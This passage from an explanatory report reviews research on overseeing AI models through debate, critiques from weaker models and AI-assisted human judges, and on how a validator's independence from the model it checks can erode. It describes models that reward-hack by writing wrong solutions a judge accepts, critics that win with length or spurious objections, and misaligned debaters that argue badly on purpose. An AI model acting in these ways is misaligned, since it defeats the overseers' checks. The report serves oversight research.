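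The critic's opening statement provided almost all the benefit, and further rounds changed few verdicts. A developer can therefore start with a single critique, which takes less compute than a full debate. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. Each pair came from a single developer, so the experiment didn't test how a judge would do with a critic from another lineage.

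Results are less encouraging on questions that a program can't check. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, still only modestly better than a coin toss, while consultancy didn't help.

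Debate had mixed results with AI judges. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop narrowly missed statistical significance. Sonnet 4 comes from the same developer as the debaters, but one case isn't enough to show that this caused the drop.

Larger panels of AI judges didn't significantly improve accuracy. When copies of the same judge discussed a case, a minority that started with the right answer often gave it up, while a minority that started with the wrong answer was less likely to switch to the right one. This pattern reversed in panels of different judges, which is some reason to use a mixed panel if the judges will confer.

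Judging gets harder if the debaters are in training, because they learn what persuades the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on math problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the model was trained on the answer key.

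At first, the critic learned to win almost every debate by writing longer and longer critiques. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which also left the critic less room to explain itself. In similar experiments, Wells and colleagues found that critics learned to win with spurious objections. A developer that uses debate only to reach verdicts, and doesn't train the debaters on the results, should have less trouble with this.

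Debate also depends on the debaters making an honest effort. If both are copies of a misaligned target, the one playing the critic may argue badly on purpose. Kenton and colleagues prompted their models to be misaligned and found that the training reward overcame the prompt. However, a goal the model acquired in training is probably harder to overcome than a prompt, and a developer that uses debate only for verdicts doesn't give the debaters such a reward.

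### Critiques from a weaker model

Jin and colleagues ask the weak model only to comment on the strong model's answer, not to label or judge it. The strong model then uses the comment to revise its answer. The comment can be quite general, such as a suggestion to look for a missing condition.

In one test, Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, commented on answers from Phi-4, which has 14 billion. Phi-4's accuracy rose from 61.6% to 72.1% at following instructions, but only from 50.5% to 52.0% on difficult science questions. In another test, Qwen3-1.7B helped Qwen3-8B solve 45 of 60 competition math problems instead of 43, although the smaller model could solve only 24 by itself.

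Bad critiques removed the benefit. Given 16 attempts at each science question, Phi-4 got at least one right answer on 83.8% of the questions without critiques and on 90.4% with them. The figure was 83.3% when Jin and colleagues reused critiques that had previously turned a right answer into a wrong one. They didn't test whether the strong model would have improved just as much by rereading its own answer, so the weak critic's feedback may not account for all of the improvement.

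The researchers then trained strong models to answer as if they had received a useful critique. Average accuracy on the instruction test rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On science questions, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% but fell to 39.3% by the end of training. The researchers kept only critiques that led to an answer they knew was correct, so a developer would need ground-truth labels to do the same.

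This method improves answers but doesn't produce a verdict on the model that wrote them. A target with a hidden flaw could accept every comment and keep the flaw. But a developer could adapt the method by having the outsider list specific concerns about a transcript, then having a stronger model or a person investigate each one. Listing concerns would require less ability than reaching a full verdict, and the outsider might raise some that a related peer would overlook. Jin and colleagues didn't test this arrangement, and their critics came from the same model families as the strong models.

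### Confirmation bias in people who judge with AI help

People who judge with an AI assistant tend to favor information that fits what they already believe, including a belief that the assistant is usually right. Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The participants could question a model that was right on three of the four. Their accuracy rose from about 56% before the conversation to 71% after it, which was still below the 75% they would have scored by copying the model's answers.

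Some participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy, but it made them more accurate when the model was wrong. The second result is more useful for a validator, whose main job is to catch the target's mistakes.

An earlier experiment by Bowman and others, published in 2022, had a more encouraging result, since people and a model together did better than either alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data, they found that the participants had probably benefited from knowing things the model didn't. This advantage will shrink as models improve. Comparing people's accuracy only before and after they get help can therefore be misleading, so researchers should also compare the assisted judge with the assistant alone.

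### How help can make an outsider less independent

A weak validator usually needs help from a stronger model, and the strongest model available is often related to the target. The validator may then pick up that model's blind spots along with its abilities. For each method, the table covers this risk, whether the method needs the target's cooperation, and what would show that the method had failed.

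| Method | Does it need the target's cooperation? | Does it bring the target's lineage back in? | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a strong validator on the outsider's labels | Only if the developer trains a copy of the target | Yes, if the strong model is related | It passes planted flaws that the outsider catches |
| Debate | Yes, if the target is a debater | Yes, if either debater is related | Misses don't fall, or the longer argument wins whichever side is right |
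| One critique from a stronger model | No, if another model writes it | Yes, if the critic is related | The judge accepts critiques that are wrong |
| Comments from the outsider on the target's answers | Yes, because the target does the revising | Yes, because the revision is the target's own work | Answers improve but a planted flaw remains |
| A person with an AI assistant | No, if the assistant is another model | Yes, if the assistant is related | The person agrees with the assistant as often when it is wrong as when it is right |

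Help can even make an outsider a better judge but a worse second check. In the earlier example, the developer's own check misses 20% of flaws, the outsider misses 40%, and about 10% get past both. Now suppose that critiques from a related peer cut the outsider's miss rate to 30% but raise its error correlation with the developer's check from 0.1 to 0.5. The share that both miss is then

0.2 × 0.3 + 0.5 × √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.06 + 0.092 ≈ 15%

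In this example, the help is worthwhile only if the correlation stays below about 0.22.

The developer can guard against this by having the outsider record its verdict before it sees any help. The developer should then keep every flaw the outsider reported unless a log or a person shows that the report was wrong. That way the helper can add reports of flaws but can't remove any on its own. The outsider should also give more weight to a related model's objections than to its approval. It can check a specific objection against the transcript, but the related model may find nothing wrong because it shares a blind spot with the model being validated.

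Before relying on any of these methods, the developer should test the outside validator on the same planted flaws with and without help. The developer should count the flaws the validator catches only with help, and those it catches alone but drops after reading the critique. Some critiques should be deliberately wrong. If the validator accepts most of those, it is deferring to the critic, and the developer should use its unaided verdicts.
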